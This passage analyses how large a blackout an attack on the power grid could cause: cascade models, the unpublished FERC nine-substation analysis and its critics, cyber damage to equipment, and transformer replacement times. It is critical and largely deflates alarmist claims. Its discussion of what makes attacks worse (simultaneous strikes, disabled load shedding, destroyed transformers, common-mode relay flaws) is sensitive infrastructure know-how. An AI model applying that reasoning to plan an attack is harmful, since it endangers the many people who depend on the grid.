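The attack, the lines and the flows are the same in all three rows. The first rule is the most optimistic because it assumes that 6 GW of load shedding happens in time, and the third is the most pessimistic because it leaves no chance for load shedding to work. Readers of an estimate of how far a cascade would spread should check early which rule it uses, because the rule can determine whether the estimated outage is regional or national.

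### A billion double failures in Europe

Titz and colleagues ran these steps on a simplified continental grid with 600 nodes and 1,042 connections. They planned a least-cost power system for each of several levels of carbon emissions and calculated its operation over a year in three-hour intervals, requiring that the grid could always survive the loss of any single line. They then removed lines in pairs, simulating about 1.1 billion double failures for each emissions level.

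When the grid did split, the most common result was that no island broke the 1 Hz rule. The next most common was a small blackout, with less than a fifth of demand lost. Blackouts of more than 80 percent of demand were rare, but they became about a hundred times more frequent when emissions fell from roughly today's level to zero. Wind and solar plants do not normally add inertia, and they tend to be further from customers, which puts more power on long lines. The lowest rotating energy in the year fell from 367 to 180 GW-seconds. By the frequency formula, at Europe's 50 Hz, the frequency of an undivided grid would then change by 1 Hz per second after a loss of 7.2 GW instead of 14.7 GW.

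Almost no blackouts fell between 20 and 80 percent. Titz and colleagues explain that an imbalance big enough to bring down most of the grid will nearly always bring down the smaller pieces too. The 1 Hz rule probably contributes, because it blacks out an island either completely or not at all. If the model included load shedding, some near-total blackouts would be partial.

The study treats every double failure as equally likely, so it gives the odds of a blackout once two lines have failed, but not the odds that they fail. That suits an estimate for a cyberattack fairly well, since the attacker causes the initial failures. But disabling two lines is a small attack, and the pairs that cause the largest blackouts are a tiny fraction of all pairs. The risk is also cheap to reduce. With emissions at 20 percent of their 1990 level, adding twelve lines reserved for emergencies rather than trade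 brought severe blackouts back to today's level for about €140 million a year.

### Can a map of the grid predict blackouts?

The simplest cascade models are topological. They treat the grid as a map of points and links, without modelling the flow of electricity. When a point fails, its load moves to its neighbours, and any neighbour that then exceeds its capacity fails in turn.

One such model reached the US Congress. Wang and Rong (2009), in *Cascade-Based Attack Vulnerability on the U.S. Power Grid*, gave each node j a load

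Lⱼ = (kⱼ × Σ kₘ)ᵃ

where kⱼ is the number of links at the node, the sum adds up the links at each of its neighbours, and a is a number that the modeller picks. A substation with three links, whose neighbours have eight between them, would have a load of 24 if a is 1 and 4.9 if a is 0.5. No generation, demand or voltage enters the formula. When a was below 0.7, removing the nodes with the lowest loads did more harm than removing those with the highest. At 0.7 the two attacks did about equal harm.

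*Bringing down the electric grid* (Brown, 2010) reports that a military analyst told Congress in March 2010 that, on this model, an attack on a small, unimportant part of the grid might bring down the whole grid. Hines and colleagues wanted to test that kind of claim. They object that when a node fails, the flow shifts at once to every other available path, in proportions set by the laws of circuits, rather than passing from neighbour to neighbour. A neighbour that would take on the load in a topological model may carry nothing, while a line a hundred miles away overloads.

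Researchers took 40 control areas of the Eastern Interconnection, with 29,261 buses in total, from an industry planning model. They removed up to ten nodes from each area and compared two map-based measures of damage with the size of the blackout in a DC power-flow simulation of the cascade.

| Ten nodes removed from an area | Average blackout |
|---|---|
| Those carrying the most power | 72 percent of demand |
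| Chosen at random | 20 percent |
| Those carrying the least power | 5 percent |

The finding about low-load nodes did not hold once the model included power flows. Like that model, the map-based measures ranked targeted attacks as worse than random failures, but in individual runs the better of them had a correlation of only 0.48 with blackout size. Many disturbances that barely affected the map produced very large blackouts.

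Hines and colleagues compared the topological model with a better model, not with real blackouts, so strictly they showed only that the topological result depends on leaving out the physics. That is enough to reject the result as a guide to which nodes matter. Wang and Rong also used a measure of load that differs from power flow, and its exponent was a free parameter that wasn't based on measurements.

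The 72 percent figure is a share of only one control area, simulated apart from its neighbours. An average area in the study had about 730 buses, so ten nodes were 1.4 percent of it. The same share of the whole interconnection, which had 49,907 buses in the data, would be about 680 nodes. Blumsack told Brown that blacking out half of the United States would be "much more difficult" than some of the earlier models implied.

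### Steady flows and full dynamics

DC power-flow models like the one in the five-line example are "quasi-steady", meaning that they move from one settled state to the next and skip the swings in between. This makes them fast enough for very large numbers of runs. The best-known family, OPA, adds a slower cycle of demand growth and upgrades. As *Resilience and performance of the power grid* (2020) describes it, demand grows by about 2 percent a year, and each line has a small chance of failing every day. When a failure leads to a blackout, engineers upgrade the lines that overloaded. Over simulated decades, growth uses up spare capacity and upgrades restore it, so the grid stays near the point where small failures can become large ones.

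OPA can estimate how often large blackouts happen over many years. It is less suited to finding the worst attack, because its initial failures are random. According to *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024), there is also not enough statistical evidence for its central idea that real grids organise themselves into a near-critical state.

Dynamic models follow the rotors, voltages and relay timers from moment to moment. In *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems*, Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues (2014) simulated the same 1,200 random pairs of line failures with a dynamic model and a DC model of the 2,383-bus Polish grid. In most runs of the dynamic model, nothing further failed, but its largest loss was 24,602 MW, about nine times the DC model's largest loss of 2,639 MW.

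Much of that difference arises because Song and colleagues counted a run as a complete blackout whenever the computer could not solve the dynamic model's equations, which happened in 31 of the 1,200 runs. This is sometimes right, because equations with no solution can mean that voltages would collapse, but sometimes the solver has simply failed. The choice largely determines the average loss. In one version of the model, the 2.5 percent of runs that ended in total loss contribute about 615 MW of the 644 MW average. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their model may exaggerate how often very large blackouts occur.

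The simulated loss also depends surprisingly strongly on how customers' equipment responds to low voltage. Equipment whose consumption drops with the voltage, such as a simple heater, relieves some of the strain on the grid, while equipment that draws nearly constant power does not. The average loss ranged from 644 to 889 MW when only this assumption changed.

The two models also predicted different routes for the cascade. Song and colleagues took 336 pairs of lines already known to cause large cascades and measured the overlap between the sets of lines that failed in each model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.19 for the whole cascade and 0.35 for the first ten failures. The DC model is therefore more useful for predicting the early part of a cascade than its final size.

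*Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (Dai, Preece and Panteli, 2022) similarly compared a DC model with a dynamic model on an artificial 200-bus grid. Cascades involved more lines in the DC model because it disconnected every overloaded line at once. In the dynamic model, the most overloaded lines disconnected first, and load shedding then often relieved the rest. But the DC model underestimated the smaller losses of supply because it missed local frequency swings that cause load shedding.

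Simulating the full dynamics takes a lot of computing time. Dai and colleagues needed 14.8 hours on a desktop computer to simulate 1,000 double failures on the 200-bus grid, or 53 seconds each. At that speed, the 1.1 billion double failures in one European scenario would take more than 1,800 years, and each run would be slower on a larger grid. A common compromise is to screen many combinations with a steady-state model and then check the worst with a dynamic one, as in *Impact Assessment of Hypothesized Cyberattacks on Interconnected Bulk Power Systems* (2018). But the screening can miss a dangerous combination that only the dynamic model would reveal.

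### When the damage is more than the sum of its parts

Dynamic simulation is most useful when several disturbances interact. In *GRID-MRI*, Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos (2026) studied a 39-bus test grid with winter demand of about 7,600 MW, in which nine solar plants had replaced 1,540 MW of conventional generation. They modelled three attacks of increasing size, loosely based on the December 2025 cyberattack on Polish energy infrastructure.

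| Solar plants lost | Power lost | Fastest fall | Lowest frequency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 MW | 0.04 Hz per second | 59.96 Hz | stable |
| 6 | 1,115 MW | 0.27 Hz per second | 58.80 Hz | collapse |
| 9 | 1,540 MW | 0.40 Hz per second | 58.53 Hz | collapse |

Disconnecting the plants one at a time in separate runs never destabilized the grid. Adding up those separate responses also predicted a stable grid. But losing six or nine plants within seconds pulled the remaining generators out of step. In both collapses, the frequency changed by well under 1 Hz per second, so the rule in the European study would have classed them as safe. A limit on the rate of change can miss collapses like these, and it can also class a safe event as a collapse.

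Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos report that the coordinated attacks did 3.72 and 4.09 times as much damage as the separate attacks added together. These ratios compare scores for lost performance over time, not customers or megawatts. The scores count performance as zero from the moment of collapse, so a longer simulation would probably give higher ratios. The switch from stable to unstable is a sounder result than the ratios.

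Even that switch depends on what the model includes. The study mentions no automatic load shedding, and it defines collapse as a drop of more than 1 Hz in the average frequency or a spread of more than 1 Hz between generators. Load shedding might have prevented the drop, though it is less certain to keep generators in step. For the largest attack, the loss of all 7,600 MW is assumed from the collapse, not counted from customers the simulation disconnected.

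Researchers have disagreed about how much protection equipment limits attacks that switch many household devices on or off at once. In 2018, simulations in *BlackIoT* produced local outages and, in the worst cases, large blackouts. A year later, *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* used a cascade model that included the grid's protection equipment, and the large-scale consequences disappeared. *MaDIoT 2.0*, by Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, then challenged the assumption that protection always works and found that a more intelligent attacker could still cause serious trouble. Cardenas had also co-written the 2019 paper. Load shedding and relays make most crude attacks far less harmful, but an estimate that assumes they never fail is assuming in advance that the outage will stay small.

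### From a test grid to a continent

A grid with 9 or 39 buses is enough to show that a mechanism exists. The 39-bus study, for example, shows that generators can survive each of several losses alone but not all of them together. Small grids also let researchers vary one assumption at a time and see its effect.

Small test grids can't show how far a failure would spread. A 39-bus grid is so small that a collapse almost inevitably takes in the whole system. On a continental grid, the same loss might black out one region, split the network along a weak boundary, or do very little. The smaller of the two attacks that collapsed the 39-bus grid removed about 15 percent of demand. That share would be 7.3 GW in Region R and about 6 GW in Britain, so an attacker would have to reach far more equipment than six solar plants.

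Scaling the attack in a nine-bus model to a percentage of national generation is also unsafe because the model lacks features of a large interconnection that affect how far a failure spreads. A large interconnection has many routes for power, more inertia and more reserves in total, which help limit the failure. But it also has long corridors, distant groups of generators that can swing against each other, and several operators who each see only part of the network, which can make the failure worse.

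The European study has the opposite problem. It covers a continent but merges many substations into each of its 600 nodes, so it can indicate where the grid might split but not what would happen if one substation inside a node failed.

Larger models need many more runs as well. On Dai and colleagues' 200-bus grid, the average loss stabilized after about 1,000 random double failures. On a 2,000-bus grid, it was still rising after 2,000 such failures because the rare large cascades had not yet appeared often enough. Simulating every double failure on that grid would take more than 2 million runs, not counting triple failures or different times of day.

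*Bit2Watt* (2026) simulated disturbances from data centres on a 9,241-bus European grid and found that small changes near the edge of stability led to very different sequences of line failures. It concludes that an attacker with partial knowledge would find it hard to optimise an attack. Hines made the same point to Brown, saying that removing the biggest substation caused the largest blackout on average but sometimes caused hardly any. An attacker may therefore be unable to reliably cause the worst case in a cascade model. For the same reason, an attacker could also cause a bigger outage than planned.

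### Checking the models against real grids

These models are less well validated than their detail might suggest. Complete records of blackouts are rare, partly because utilities keep them confidential, and Dai and colleagues note that few simulators can be compared with a particular historical cascade. A model tuned to reproduce one past blackout may be no better at predicting the next.

Researchers therefore mostly compare the statistics of simulated and real blackouts. Real blackouts have a "heavy-tailed" distribution of sizes, meaning that very large ones are much more common than a bell curve would predict, and a model that produces such a distribution passes one test. Song and colleagues' dynamic model and the DC model both passed, yet their largest losses differed by a factor of nine, so an analyst cannot use this test to decide which of the two worst cases to believe.

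How failures spread provides a somewhat stronger check on the models. In both of Dai and colleagues' models, each round of line failures led to proportionally more failures in the next, up to about the sixth round, and utility records show a similar acceleration. Researchers have also compared OPA with outage data from the Western Interconnection, using a 1,553-bus model. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) found that the model matched how failures jump over long distances. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) describes the earlier validation as having "some success", and obtained a good match for the amount of load shed after adding the effects of bad weather to the model. But the 2017 paper fitted one of the new weather parameters to the outage data, so part of the agreement comes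 from that fitting.

All of these checks use storms, faults and equipment failures. The Swedish comparison comes closest to testing a sudden and deliberate imbalance, but it covers three disturbances that the grid survived without load shedding. No cascade model described here has been checked against a coordinated attack that brought down a large transmission grid. Estimates for the largest attacks combine well-understood physics with rules for relays, islands and failed calculations that engineers have tested mainly on much smaller events.

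## Testing the claim that nine substations could black out the United States

The best-known estimate of a nationwide American blackout comes from a staff analysis at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the high-voltage grid. FERC has never published the analysis, so outsiders know about it mostly from a newspaper story, an inspector general's inquiry, and Jon Wellinghoff, the chairman who ordered the analysis.

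### From a shooting to a headline

In April 2013, gunmen fired on a substation near San Jose, California, for 19 minutes and left before the police arrived. They knocked out 17 large transformers but did not cause a blackout. Eleven months later the police had still arrested nobody, according to WGBH (2014). Wellinghoff called the attack the most significant act of domestic terrorism ever involving the grid, but The Durango Herald reported that the FBI had repeatedly said it found no indications of terrorism.

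The analysis behind the nine-substation claim was under way before this attack, though accounts of the claim often begin with it. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015), Wellinghoff told his staff in February or March 2013 to identify critical substations and simulate their loss. After a first briefing in March, he asked for scenarios that would make the national grid collapse, and he received them in mid-April. The staff were therefore looking for failures that would be enough to cause a collapse. That was reasonable, but their results don't show how likely those failures are.

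Wellinghoff and his staff presented the results to industry and federal officials from June to October 2013, and he left FERC that November. The public learned of the analysis on 12 March 2014 from the Wall Street Journal. Smith (2014), in *U.S. Risks National Blackout From Small-Scale Attack*, reported two different statements:

- People familiar with the analysis said that coordinated attacks in all three interconnections could cause a coast-to-coast blackout if they disabled as few as nine substations on a day of extreme summer heat. Different sets of nine gave similar results. The blackout could last "for weeks, if not months".
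- A FERC memo from June 2013 put the outage at 18 months or more, but it began: "Destroy nine interconnection substations and a transformer manufacturer". Its author was Leonard Tao, the director of external affairs, who said his job was to help Wellinghoff simplify the analysis for briefings.

Later accounts soon left out the factory. Helena, an organisation that campaigns on grid security, writes that the failure of nine particular substations would cause a blackout of around 18 months. In August 2026 Christopher Cox revived the claim in the New York Times Magazine. *Darkness Visible*, in the newsletter NextDraft, reprinted his article's line that with nine substations "you can black out the entire United States". Fitzgerald (2026), in *What if America Went Completely Dark?*, recommended the article under a subheading that said the blackout "could last years" if enough transformers failed.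 Two weeks later Shonkwiler (2026), in *An 18-Month Blackout and Other Horrors*, wrote that FERC had first warned of an 18-month blackout in 2013, and said he had not read the Times article. FERC issued no such warning, and the figure comes from one internal memo that a newspaper reporter saw.

FERC declined to discuss the analysis with the Journal or release it. It has not published the level of demand its staff assumed, how they treated load shedding, or what they counted as a collapse, so nobody outside the agency can rerun the calculation.

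### A collapse and an 18-month outage are separate claims

The headline combines two claims, that all three interconnections would collapse and that they would stay dark for 18 months. Each would be true only under its own set of conditions.

| Condition | Needed for | If it does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| The grids are already near their limits | collapse | spare capacity absorbs some of the losses |
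| All nine substations fail almost at once | collapse | operators can adjust generation between failures |
| Load shedding and other protection fail or fall short | collapse | some customers lose power and the rest keep it |
| No island that breaks away can keep running | collapse | parts of the country stay lit |
| Transformers are destroyed and no usable spares exist | 18 months | repairs finish sooner |
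| Operators cannot serve anyone with the equipment that survives | 18 months | the blackout turns into a shortage |

All nine substations would have to fail together, which is less likely than it may seem. Even if each strike had an independent 90 percent chance of success, all nine would succeed only 39 percent of the time.

A power-flow analysis can provide some evidence of a collapse by showing that losing certain substations would overload the remaining lines, or by finding no solution to its equations. Neither result proves a collapse, because the analysis models only steady flows and omits the swings that can disconnect generators, and finding no solution may only mean that the solver failed.

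The cascade would also have to cause nearly all of the outage. In the regional study by Salmeron and colleagues, which left out cascades, losing five substations cut off only about a tenth of peak demand, so failures would have to spread very far to black out all three interconnections.

A power-flow analysis cannot produce the 18-month estimate because its equations don't model time, repair crews, spare parts or factories. Tao's memo had to add an assumption from outside the electrical network, that a transformer manufacturer was also destroyed. Smith attributes the long duration partly to a belief among some people at FERC that large transformers are hard to replace. That belief has good grounds, but a blackout doesn't necessarily last as long as a replacement transformer takes to arrive.

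Suppose attackers destroy substations that connect 20 GW of Region R's power plants, and the whole region goes dark. Operators need three days to restart the other 40 GW, which the surviving lines can carry, but the replacements for the destroyed substations take 18 months, or about 548 days.

| Region R | Share of demand unserved | Duration | Outage-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout and restart | 100 percent | 3 days | 3 |
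| Shortage until the transformers arrive | 20 percent | 545 days | 109 |
| Total | | 548 days | 112 |
| The headline version | 100 percent | 548 days | 548 |

The headline overstates the outage almost fivefold. The smaller outage would still be a disaster, with each customer losing an average of 4.8 hours of power a day for a year and a half. On a real grid, demand falls at night and in mild weather, so such a shortage would disappear for many hours of the year.

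The outage would reach the full 548 outage-days only if something stopped the surviving plants from restarting or reaching any customers. In a passage that Fitzgerald quotes, Cox suggests this could happen because many utilities need fossil fuel to black-start their generators, and supplies could run out. This argument about restarting the grid needs evidence about fuel stocks and deliveries, which the nine-substation analysis cannot provide.

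### Wellinghoff's case

Wellinghoff has a stronger argument than the headline claim of an 18-month blackout. His staff based the analysis on models from FERC and the industry, and the result did not depend on one particular combination of substations. Some experts told the Journal that other widely used simulations gave similar results. Real cascades have also started with small failures. In September 2011, the failure of one transmission line in Arizona led to an outage for millions of people there and in Southern California.

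The California shooting then showed that people with rifles could disable a large substation in minutes and escape. No blackout followed, but Wellinghoff feared that the attack was a rehearsal for something bigger.

His most persuasive point is that protecting the key substations would be affordable. He told Smith that probably fewer than 100 substations in the country needed protection from physical attack, and that protecting them was "neither a monumental task, nor is it an inordinate sum of money". If he is right, the work could be worth doing even if a national collapse is very unlikely, because losing a few of those substations could still black out a region. In the longer run, he wanted to break the grid up into "more distributed systems" (quoted in Naked Capitalism, 2016).

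He told the inspector general that the material came from public sources, that he had always meant to share it so companies could fix the problem, and that he had discussed only the general nature of the weaknesses with the press.

### What his critics disputed

Many of Wellinghoff's critics objected to the publicity without disputing the engineering, so their objections don't show whether losing nine substations would black out the country. Cheryl LaFleur, FERC's acting chairwoman when the story appeared, accused the Journal of irresponsibility (Courthouse News, *FERC Blasts WSJ for Reporting Blackout Risk*). She later told Kuckro (2015), in *FERC moving to protect ‘sensitive’ information on the grid*, that FERC should have consulted the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security before sharing the material. A Senate speech (Congressional Record, 2014) called Wellinghoff's description of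 the California attack "sensational" and pointed to the industry's yearly security conferences and grid exercises.

In a May 2026 article in Fortune (2026), engineers point out that the United States has three grids. That is a good answer to people who imagine a single national grid, but a weaker one to FERC, whose staff simulated attacks on all three. The article's example of Hurricane Ida is more useful because it shows that severe damage and a long local outage need not cause a continental collapse. In August 2021 the storm knocked out all eight transmission lines into New Orleans. The city lost its normal grid supply, and recovery took weeks in some places, but the Eastern Interconnection kept running. However, one storm in one area is a milder test than simultaneous attacks on sites chosen for their importance.

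The most direct challenge came from the Department of Energy, whose officials reviewed the analysis in August 2014 to decide whether to classify it. They concluded that it assumed all the targeted generating stations were running at peak output, every safety system designed to prevent such a collapse stopped working, and nobody could restore the substations. They called these assumptions "highly unlikely". Even so, they wrote that losing the substations would break an interconnection into "islands of power" for a time that the analysis did not specify, and that some supply would survive.

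If that reading is correct, the analysis supports neither half of the headline, because it does not predict a blackout of the whole country or say how long the outage would last. But "islands of power" could mean that most customers keep their supply or that very few do. When Region R split in two, between 3 million and 25 million people were cut off, depending on the rule for the islands. We cannot tell from the department's published words which end of that range the analysis was closer to.

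The review was not neutral either, because officials from FERC and both departments had a reason to want the analysis unclassified. They thought classifying it would stop them from sharing it with utilities. FERC's staff, some of whom had described the results as potentially devastating in 2013, now called the scenarios "hypothetical". The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General concluded that the staff had discredited their own work, intentionally or not. In the same inspection, the office called the material extremely sensitive. Both judgements can be right, because a list of important substations would be useful to an attacker even if losing them would not black out the country.

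The day before the inspector general's findings came out, Kuckro suggested to Wellinghoff that a few substations could not bring down the grid and that an attack was unlikely to succeed. "I challenge that," Wellinghoff replied. His office did not respond to the findings, including the passage on safety systems. Without seeing the analysis, outsiders can't tell whether FERC's staff assumed that load shedding would fail or used a model that left it out. An omission would be easier to correct, because the same failures could be simulated again with load shedding included.

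### New rules for substations

Before 2014, no federal rule required utilities to protect vital substations other than those at nuclear plants. FERC ordered a physical security standard in March 2014. Smith's story revealing the analysis cannot have prompted the order, because it already mentions the June deadline for proposals. FERC approved the standard, CIP-014, that November. It requires owners to identify any substation whose loss could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading within an interconnection. They must then assess the threats to it and write a security plan, and outside reviewers must check the work.

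The standard addresses the possibility of a collapse, but it doesn't confirm the figure of nine substations. It also made the protection rules stronger than they were at the time of the 2013 analysis. It is harder to say how much safer the sites have become, because owners keep their plans confidential and the rule does not prescribe particular defences. The Secure the Grid Coalition (2023), a campaign group, petitioned FERC for new rules and complained that some critical equipment still had no protection from gunfire. It counted at least 919 physical attacks on the American grid between January 2010 and August 2022, or about 1.4 a week. None of them blacked out an interconnection, but the count includes vandalism and theft as well as sabotage, so it is weak evidence of what a coordinated attack would do.

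Utilities also have agreements to share spare transformers. One dates from 2006, seven years before Tao's memo. FERC (2018) considered another, called RESTORE, whose members nominate transformers that others can obtain after a disaster. An estimate that assumes no spares was therefore too pessimistic even in 2013, though a sharing agreement helps only if the pool holds enough transformers of the right kind.

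The inspector general found that former officials faced no penalty for disclosing sensitive but unclassified material. In December 2015, Congress gave FERC stronger powers to keep information about critical grid equipment from the public, which makes it less likely that anyone outside government can check the analysis.

### Could a cyberattack meet the same conditions?

Hackers could cause simultaneous failures more easily than gunmen, because one intrusion into a control centre may reach many substations. They would still need several intrusions or a common-mode failure to affect all three interconnections. Before today's AI systems existed, the Council on Foreign Relations judged that a major attack on the American grid would take months of planning, significant resources and a team with a broad range of expertise. It also cites 2014 testimony to Congress by Admiral Michael Rogers, then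 director of the National Security Agency, that China and a few other countries could probably shut the grid down. That is a weaker claim than saying they could keep it off.

A cyberattack might also come closer to causing the loss of the safety systems, an assumption that the Department of Energy found very unlikely. Shooting at a substation does not disable load-shedding relays hundreds of miles away, but hackers might interfere with the systems that balance the grid. Participants at a National Academies workshop warned that such interference could make a physical attack much worse. However, protection is spread over many devices and owners, so access to one control centre would not automatically disable all of it.

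The 18-month outage is much harder to cause by hacking, because it requires destroying transformers at many sites. If hackers switched off the same 20 GW in Region R without breaking anything, and the restart again took three days, the outage would come to 3 outage-days instead of 112.

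## Estimating how much equipment is destroyed and how long replacement takes

Operators can usually restart a grid within days if its equipment still works, so nearly every estimate of a months-long outage depends on equipment being destroyed. Attackers could also prolong an outage by keeping their access and switching the power off again, or by ruining the computers that control the grid. But technicians can cut off a compromised network and run many substations by hand, and replacement computers are mass-produced.

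Custom-built large power transformers can take months to replace. The US Department of Energy defines large power transformers as those that can handle at least 100 megavolt-amperes, roughly the demand of 50,000 people in Region R. The biggest weigh up to 450 tonnes. To justify an estimate that an outage would last months, an analyst has to show how many of these transformers an attack would destroy and how much demand the rest of the grid could not serve without them.

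### Can digital commands break equipment?

The best-known evidence comes from the Aurora test in March 2007, when engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, used digital commands to wreck a 2.25 MW diesel generator. The test showed that someone can seriously damage a grid machine remotely.

The test proved much less about a national outage. It would take about 4,400 generators of that size to produce 10 GW, and real power plants have fewer, much larger machines with different protection. The engineers also controlled the test site, so they did not have to break in anywhere, let alone at dozens of companies at once. Manufacturers have since sold devices that guard against this kind of damage, though utilities do not publish which sites have them. The result also doesn't automatically carry over to transformers, which work very differently from generators.

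*DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, states that cyberattacks can damage transformers. It lists cyberattacks among the rare, severe events after which replacement could take years. For the claim about damage, it cites GAO's earlier reports on threats to the grid rather than an actual case. The National Research Council was more sceptical that cyberattacks alone could cause long outages. Both could be right, because one wrecked transformer would confirm GAO's statement, while a long regional outage would require wrecking many.

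Estimating how many transformers an attack could destroy is harder than estimating whether it could destroy one. The custom designs that make transformers slow to replace also make a single attack method less likely to work on all of them. But utilities buy relays and control products from the same suppliers, so a common-mode failure in those products could expose many different transformers at once.

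The expected number of transformers destroyed is the number of sites the attackers reach multiplied by the chance that they destroy the transformer at each one. If they reach 40 sites, they destroy an average of 36 transformers when the chance is 90 percent and two when it is 5 percent. Neither Aurora nor the official reports give any basis for choosing between those percentages, so the number destroyed in a cyberattack scenario is usually an assumption. That assumption is easier to defend when the scenario includes saboteurs on the ground. GAO notes that hackers could help saboteurs by disabling a substation's security systems.

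### How long a new transformer takes

Before the current shortage, buyers waited about a year for a transformer. Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet* cites a 2014 Department of Energy study for the 2010 figures. The most widely quoted recent figures come from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, in its *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* and in a 2025 survey reported in POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft by the council that advises the US president on infrastructure, gives an official estimate. For 2026, S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026) includes an interview with the head of Hitachi Energy, the world's largest transformer maker, and pv magazine (2026) reports an estimate by PwC analysts.

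| Date | Equipment | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Large power transformers | 5 to 16 months, or 18 to 24 when demand was high | Reliamag |
| 2021 | Transformers, average | about 50 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| 2024 | Transformers, average | 120 weeks (80 to 210 for large units) | Wood Mackenzie |
| June 2024 | Power transformers | 2 to 4 years | NIAC |
| Mid-2025 | Power transformers, average | 128 weeks | POWER Magazine |
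| Mid-2025 | Generator transformers, average | 144 weeks | POWER Magazine |
| January 2026 | Large transformers from Hitachi Energy | up to 40 months | S&P Global |
| May 2026 | High-capacity transformers | up to 4 years | pv magazine |

The figures for 2026 are upper limits, so they do not show that the average has risen since 2025. The longest waits were already about four years in 2024, and Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* describes the wait for generator transformers, the ones at power plants, as easing slightly in mid-2025. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) explains that the survey sorts transformers by type and not by voltage, so each average combines units of different voltages. A utility replacing one of the largest units could wait much longer than the average.

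The 18 months in the 2013 FERC memo was a reasonable figure for a long wait at the time. Delivery can now take two and a half years because factories are busier, but the longer wait does not reduce the ability of the surviving plants and lines to serve customers. Delivery time is therefore a poor estimate of how long a blackout would last.

Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, disputes that there is a shortage. He told POWER Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approved the drawings. He has a financial interest in this claim, and the magazine could not easily check it. He blames the long waits on utilities' approved-supplier lists and qualification rules, which utilities could relax after an attack. If he is even partly right, an emergency order could arrive much sooner than a normal one.

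### Why the wait is so long

Skilled workers wind a transformer's copper coils by hand, and its core needs grain-oriented steel that only one American company makes. Some components also have long waits. In 2012 the National Research Council thought that large bushings, the insulated terminals that carry current into the transformer's tank, could take "many weeks" to replace. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reports waits of two years.

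Most of the delay, though, is probably time spent in a queue. In 2010 many factories could deliver a large transformer within a year of the order, and the way they make them has changed little since, but demand has grown. According to POWER Magazine, American demand rose by 274 percent for generator transformers and 116 percent for substation transformers between 2019 and 2025, and the supply of power transformers in 2025 fell about 30 percent short of demand. Hitachi Energy's chief executive told S&P Global that the company adds capacity only where it already has orders or agreements to fill it. New American plants should open in 2027 and 2028, but Gordon (2026), in *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, expects the shortage to last through 2030.

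Queues matter less in an emergency, because utilities can agree to let the victim of an attack go first. The US government can also use the Defense Production Act to order domestic manufacturers to prioritize certain contracts. But this power has limited reach, because the United States imported over 80 percent of its large power transformers in 2019, according to a Commerce Department count that GAO cites. In 2025, American factories still met only 20 percent of demand, according to RMI's *Solving the Gridlock*. For imported transformers, the government would depend on foreign companies and on other countries' willingness to wait.

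Going to the front of the queue also helps less when more transformers are destroyed. If replacements ordered with priority start to arrive after a year, at five a month, the last of 20 would arrive after about 16 months and the last of 200 after more than four years.

### Repairs, spares and temporary units

Many damaged transformers don't need replacing. GAO puts the damage from the 2013 shooting in California at more than $15 million. Replacing all 17 damaged transformers could have cost several times that, since a new large transformer can cost as much as $10 million. The low bill and the 27-day recovery suggest that the utility mostly repaired them. S&P Global cites reports that the war in Ukraine has destroyed 7,000 transformers, though that count may include many small ones. Hitachi's chief executive said that Ukraine had not become much of an export market, because Ukrainians are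 good at repairing transformers and building their own.

If repair is impossible, a utility looks for a spare. There is no reliable public count of spares, and a count would not help much because a spare has to match the voltage, capacity and layout of the site. Some utilities cannot afford to keep any. Moving a spare can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and even one that matches the site takes time to install.

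Members of the Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP), a sharing agreement from 2006, must keep a set number of transformers and sell them to another member if terrorists disable that member's substations and the president declares an emergency. That condition could be hard to meet after a cyberattack, because it may take weeks to establish who was responsible or whether there was an attack at all. Grid Assurance, a company that keeps its own stock for subscribers, explicitly covers cyberattacks. Anyone who counts on shared spares should check which events release them. ICF's *Assessment of Large Power Transformer Risk Mitigation Strategies* (2017) compares these conditions for several programmes.

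The officials and companies GAO interviewed thought that the lack of standard designs would make a government stockpile of transformers difficult. A stockpile could also worsen the shortage by competing with utilities for new ones. Gordon agrees, and would rather help small utilities join the sharing programmes.

Temporary equipment can stand in for some of what is destroyed until permanent replacements arrive. Utilities keep mobile substations on trailers, although their transformers may differ greatly from the large ones they would have to replace. The National Research Council favoured stockpiling "recovery" transformers, which are lighter and less efficient than permanent ones but fit more sites. In a 2012 trial, engineers moved a set of three from St. Louis to Houston and had them working within a week. The site had been prepared and there were no other emergencies, so the trial shows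 the best case for a single replacement and is of little use for estimating how long 50 at once would take.

### What destroyed power plants do to Region R

Suppose an attack permanently disables 10 GW of Region R's 60 GW of generation. The sudden loss might black out the region, but once operators have restarted the grid, the remaining 50 GW exactly meets demand, so the destroyed equipment alone leaves nobody without power. But the region has no spare capacity left. If breakdowns and maintenance take another 5 percent of the surviving plants out of service, the region is 2.5 GW short, and operators have to keep one customer in twenty disconnected at any given time.

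With 20 GW destroyed, as in the 18-month example, a fifth of demand goes unmet, and the outages rotate among customers. This is a severe shortage but not a blackout. Suppose the attack caused it by destroying 40 generator transformers, each connecting 500 MW. Replacing 20 of them restores 10 GW, which is enough to meet demand, so the shortage ends well before the last repair. Replacing the other 20 only restores the spare margin.

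The outage therefore depends heavily on how soon the first 20 replacements arrive. The table below leaves out the initial blackout and restart, and uses the 2025 average wait of 144 weeks for a normal order.

| What happens after the 40 transformers are lost | Outage-days |
|---|---|
| The whole region stays dark until the new transformers arrive | 1,008 |
| Surviving plants serve four fifths of demand until then | 202 |
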